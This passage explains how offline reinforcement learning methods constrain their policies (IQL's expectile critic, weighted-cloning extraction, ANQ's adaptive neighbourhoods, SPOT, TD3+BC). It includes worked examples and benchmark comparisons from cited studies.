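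A more flexible density model is not always safer. Replacing the VAE in SPOT with a Gaussian lowered scores, especially on medium-expert data and in AntMaze. But when Han and colleagues compared the two in ACPO, the VAE did clearly worse on Walker2d medium and medium-replay and about as well elsewhere. They added noise to recorded actions and found that the VAE sometimes gave the altered actions too high a likelihood, which weakened the constraint.

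### How IQL learns values from recorded actions alone

IQL avoids this problem in the critic by never evaluating an action outside the dataset. It trains a second function, V(s), to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in each state. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, write out its two losses, which are averages over the recorded transitions:

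- V minimises |τ − 1(u<0)|·u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s).
- Q minimises (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))².

V is trained with an expectile loss. At τ = 0.5, this is ordinary squared error, so V is the average value of the recorded actions. With a higher τ, the loss penalises V more for being too low than for being too high, so V rises toward the best recorded value. The target for Q uses V(s′) instead of the value of an action chosen by an actor, so a ten-unit dose that no doctor tried cannot raise any target.

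In the rare-action example, the expectile is

V = τp / [τp + (1−τ)(1−p)],

where p is the good action's share. With p = 0.05, V is 0.11 at τ = 0.7, 0.32 at τ = 0.9 and 0.84 at τ = 0.99. The usual settings are 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze, so V stays well below the best recorded value of 1. IQL uses only allowed actions, but the frequency of those actions still affects its estimates.

This can change earlier decisions. In the hospital example, treatment A leads to routine care worth 0.5 and treatment B leads to the rare-action state. IQL at τ = 0.9 would prefer A, although a policy that took the good action after B could earn 1. Raising τ would fix this, but V would then depend on a few high estimates, some of which may be wrong. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) ran IQL with τ at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on ten D4RL datasets, and scores varied considerably.

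### Policy extraction can bring the common actions back

The critic's sample constraint does not determine what the policy does. IQL obtains its policy afterwards by cloning the recorded actions with weights exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))), where a larger β favours high-value actions more strongly. If the policy can represent any distribution, the result is

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s)·exp(βQ(s,a)),

which is the best policy under BRAC's reverse-KL penalty with α = 1/β. At β = 3, IQL's usual setting for locomotion, the policy takes the rare good action 51 percent of the time. A policy that outputs a single action and trains on squared error would do worse. It would settle at about 0.01, almost exactly between the bad action at −0.5 and the good one at +0.5, even though the critic never evaluated an action there.

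Park and colleagues tested how much extraction matters. They trained critics with IQL and two other methods that need no actor, then extracted policies from each critic in three ways. One was weighted cloning. Another followed the gradient of Q while adding a cloning term, which is TD3+BC's approach to the actor. The last drew several actions from a clone of the data and executed the one with the highest Q-value. They also varied the amounts of data for the critic and the policy separately, for a total of 15,488 runs. These are the average scores with IQL's critic:

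| Task and data | Weighted cloning | Q gradient with cloning term | Best of several draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| D4RL Walker2d | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| D4RL Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large AntMaze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm with camera | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Across all critics, following the Q gradient with a cloning term worked at least as well as weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. Its advantage was largest on the exploratory datasets, which Park and colleagues describe as highly suboptimal and diverse. On the walker's exploratory data, weighted cloning did poorly even when they raised its value weighting to 100.

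One suggested reason is that weighted cloning keeps the policy's actions within the range of the recorded actions, whereas following the gradient can move them outside it. Another is that a few records with very large weights can dominate training, so the policy overfits, as it did on a small AntMaze dataset.

The remaining reason applies most directly to poor data. Every weight is positive, so weighted cloning raises the probability of bad actions too, though less strongly. When the data contains many actions for the same state, raising the good action's probability lowers the others, because the probabilities must sum to 1. But in continuous tasks a state may appear only once, so a flexible enough network could reproduce every recorded action regardless of its weight.

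These results complicate the case against density constraints, because the extraction method that worked best on poor data uses the same cloning term that limits TD3+BC. Park and colleagues tuned the term's strength for each setting, so the result does not support a fixed weight. But it suggests that a sample-constrained critic with a tuned, density-constrained actor can work better than IQL's own extraction method.

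PIQL changes the extraction step in another way. Han and colleagues interpret IQL's weighted cloning as a KL constraint and multiply each weight by π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), so each update starts from the current policy instead of the behaviour policy. With exact probabilities, this has the same effect as CPI's moving reference. PIQL totals 738.9 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 692.4 for IQL, but it also sets τ automatically, and no experiment in the paper separates the two changes.

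### How ANQ searches near the recorded actions

A sample constraint cannot help if the best action is close to the recorded ones but not among them. ANQ, short for adaptive neighborhood-constrained Q-learning, allows the critic's targets to use actions within a radius of

ε·exp(−αA(s,a))

around each recorded action. Actions with a low advantage get a larger radius, because there is more to gain by moving away from them. Actions with a high advantage get a smaller one, which limits extrapolation error where the data are already good. In the rare-action example with α = 1, ε = 0.1 and V = 0.32, the radius is 0.14 around the bad action and 0.05 around the good one.

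Training alternates between these steps:

1. **Inner maximisation.** A network μ(s,a) proposes a change to each recorded action. It maximises Q(s, a+μ(s,a)) − λ·exp(αA(s,a))·‖μ(s,a)‖.
2. **Outer maximisation.** V(s) learns from the improved actions' values through IQL's expectile loss. It then replaces the maximum in the target for Q.
3. **Final regression.** The policy clones the improved actions a + μ(s,a), with more weight on those that have higher estimated values.

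ANQ's inner objective replaces the radius ε with a fixed λ, and a smaller λ allows larger neighbourhoods. If Q were linear, μ would be zero wherever the slope was below λ·exp(αA), and as large as its output range allowed wherever the slope was above it. In practice, ANQ therefore relies on Q curving downward to keep μ small.

ANQ needs no model of π_β. Mao and colleagues prove that, with enough records of a state, the neighbourhoods cover the whole support and extend no more than ε beyond it. But the number of records needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the action. For actions spread uniformly between −1 and 1, a radius of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 240 records for a one-dimensional action and more than a trillion for a six-dimensional one like HalfCheetah's. Robots rarely return to exactly the same state, so the theorem is more useful for understanding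 the idea behind ANQ than for explaining its scores.

ANQ also depends on how often actions appear in the data, as IQL does. In the rare-action example, neither action's neighbourhood includes the other action, so the final regression still averages two separate clusters. ANQ should help most when somewhat better actions lie close to the recorded ones.

Mao and colleagues varied λ, which controls the size of the neighbourhood. A large λ approximates a sample constraint. As they reduced it, the neighbourhood grew, the Q-values rose, and scores first improved, then fell. The Q-values diverged in some runs when the neighbourhood was too large. Adapting the radius to the advantage also helped, including on mixtures of random and expert data, but setting α to 20 could lower performance.

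Replacing μ with random noise lowered the total score on twelve locomotion datasets from 875.4 to 656.7, below IQL's 718.8. The gain therefore came from choosing better nearby actions, not merely from varying the recorded ones.

### What the benchmark totals say about each constraint

Mao and colleagues report these totals for the fifteen locomotion and six AntMaze datasets:

| Method | Constraint | Locomotion | AntMaze |
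|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Density | 1013.2 | 120.2 |
| CQL | Density | 1010.2 | 218.0 |
| IQL | Sample | 1033.1 | 392.4 |
| SPOT | Support | 1139.9 | 359.6 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 1194.5 | 441.6 |

IQL beats TD3+BC by only 20 points on locomotion. It scores 25 points higher on medium-replay data, where good actions may be rare, but 11 points lower on medium-expert data. These results fit the idea that a sample constraint in the critic helps with mixed data, while weighted cloning cancels some of the benefit.

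The type of constraint predicts total scores poorly, though, as it does scores on individual datasets. Among the methods that Mao and colleagues class as support-constrained, locomotion totals range from 581.7 for BEAR to 1200.5 for SVR, which scores slightly higher than ANQ. They also put CPI in this class, with a total of 1193.2, although it penalises divergence from a moving reference policy.

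ReBRAC, which uses a density constraint, outscores ANQ on AntMaze, though it had more tuning. ReBRAC's average score is equivalent to a total of 461. ANQ's lead over TD3+BC and CQL on AntMaze therefore does not show that a neighbourhood constraint is better than every density constraint.

Some limits on these methods have little to do with the choice of constraint. Park and colleagues continued training IQL policies online and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the policies' accuracy improved in the states they visited but hardly changed in the dataset's states. All four constraints restrict actions in recorded states, so none directly addresses errors in other states that the policy visits.

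Poorer data can even help. When Park and colleagues added noise to the expert policies that collected the data, the learned policies generally improved, because the noisier data covered more states.

### When a density constraint is still the better choice

Loosening the constraint helps little on narrow expert data. SPOT and ANQ barely outscore TD3+BC on D4RL's expert datasets, and IQL does not. Mao and colleagues themselves recommend smaller neighbourhoods for such data.

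More freedom can also do harm if the critic is unreliable. Suppose an expert takes the right action, worth 1, 99 percent of the time and a wrong action, worth 0, the other 1 percent. If the critic mistakenly rates the wrong action at 1.2, a policy that always takes the highest-rated supported action will choose it every time. Under reverse KL with α = 0.2, the policy chooses it only 2.7 percent of the time. How often an action appears in the data is a useful check on the critic when experts chose the actions, but it is misleading when the data come from a bad policy.

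SPOT's results in AntMaze show how much a support constraint can depend on the critic. When Wu and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced TD3 with SAC, SPOT performed poorly, and they attribute this to extrapolation error. They think TD3's noise on target actions helps to prevent such errors from spreading. Similarly, Han and colleagues tighten ACPO's constraint early in training because they expect the value estimates to be least accurate then.

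With little data, rare actions can look good by chance. Suppose that in 100 patient records, 80 patients received a standard treatment that helps half of patients, and two patients received each of ten other treatments, which each help only 30 percent. There is a 61 percent chance that at least one of the ten helped both of its patients. In that case, a policy that can choose any recorded treatment will switch to one that is actually worse if the critic uses the observed averages as its value estimates. If exactly one of the ten helped both of its patients, reverse KL with α = 0.2 would keep at least 65 percent of the probability on the standard treatment.

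A density constraint is not always the best choice for a small dataset. Mao and colleagues randomly discarded part of the AntMaze data and compared ANQ, SPOT and IQL on the rest. ANQ did best at almost every level, and its lead grew as the data shrank, provided its neighbourhoods were large enough. They left out CQL because it had done poorly on the full datasets, so the test includes no density-constrained method. But it suggests that when the data leave gaps between useful actions, some freedom to choose actions outside the dataset can matter more than caution about rare actions.
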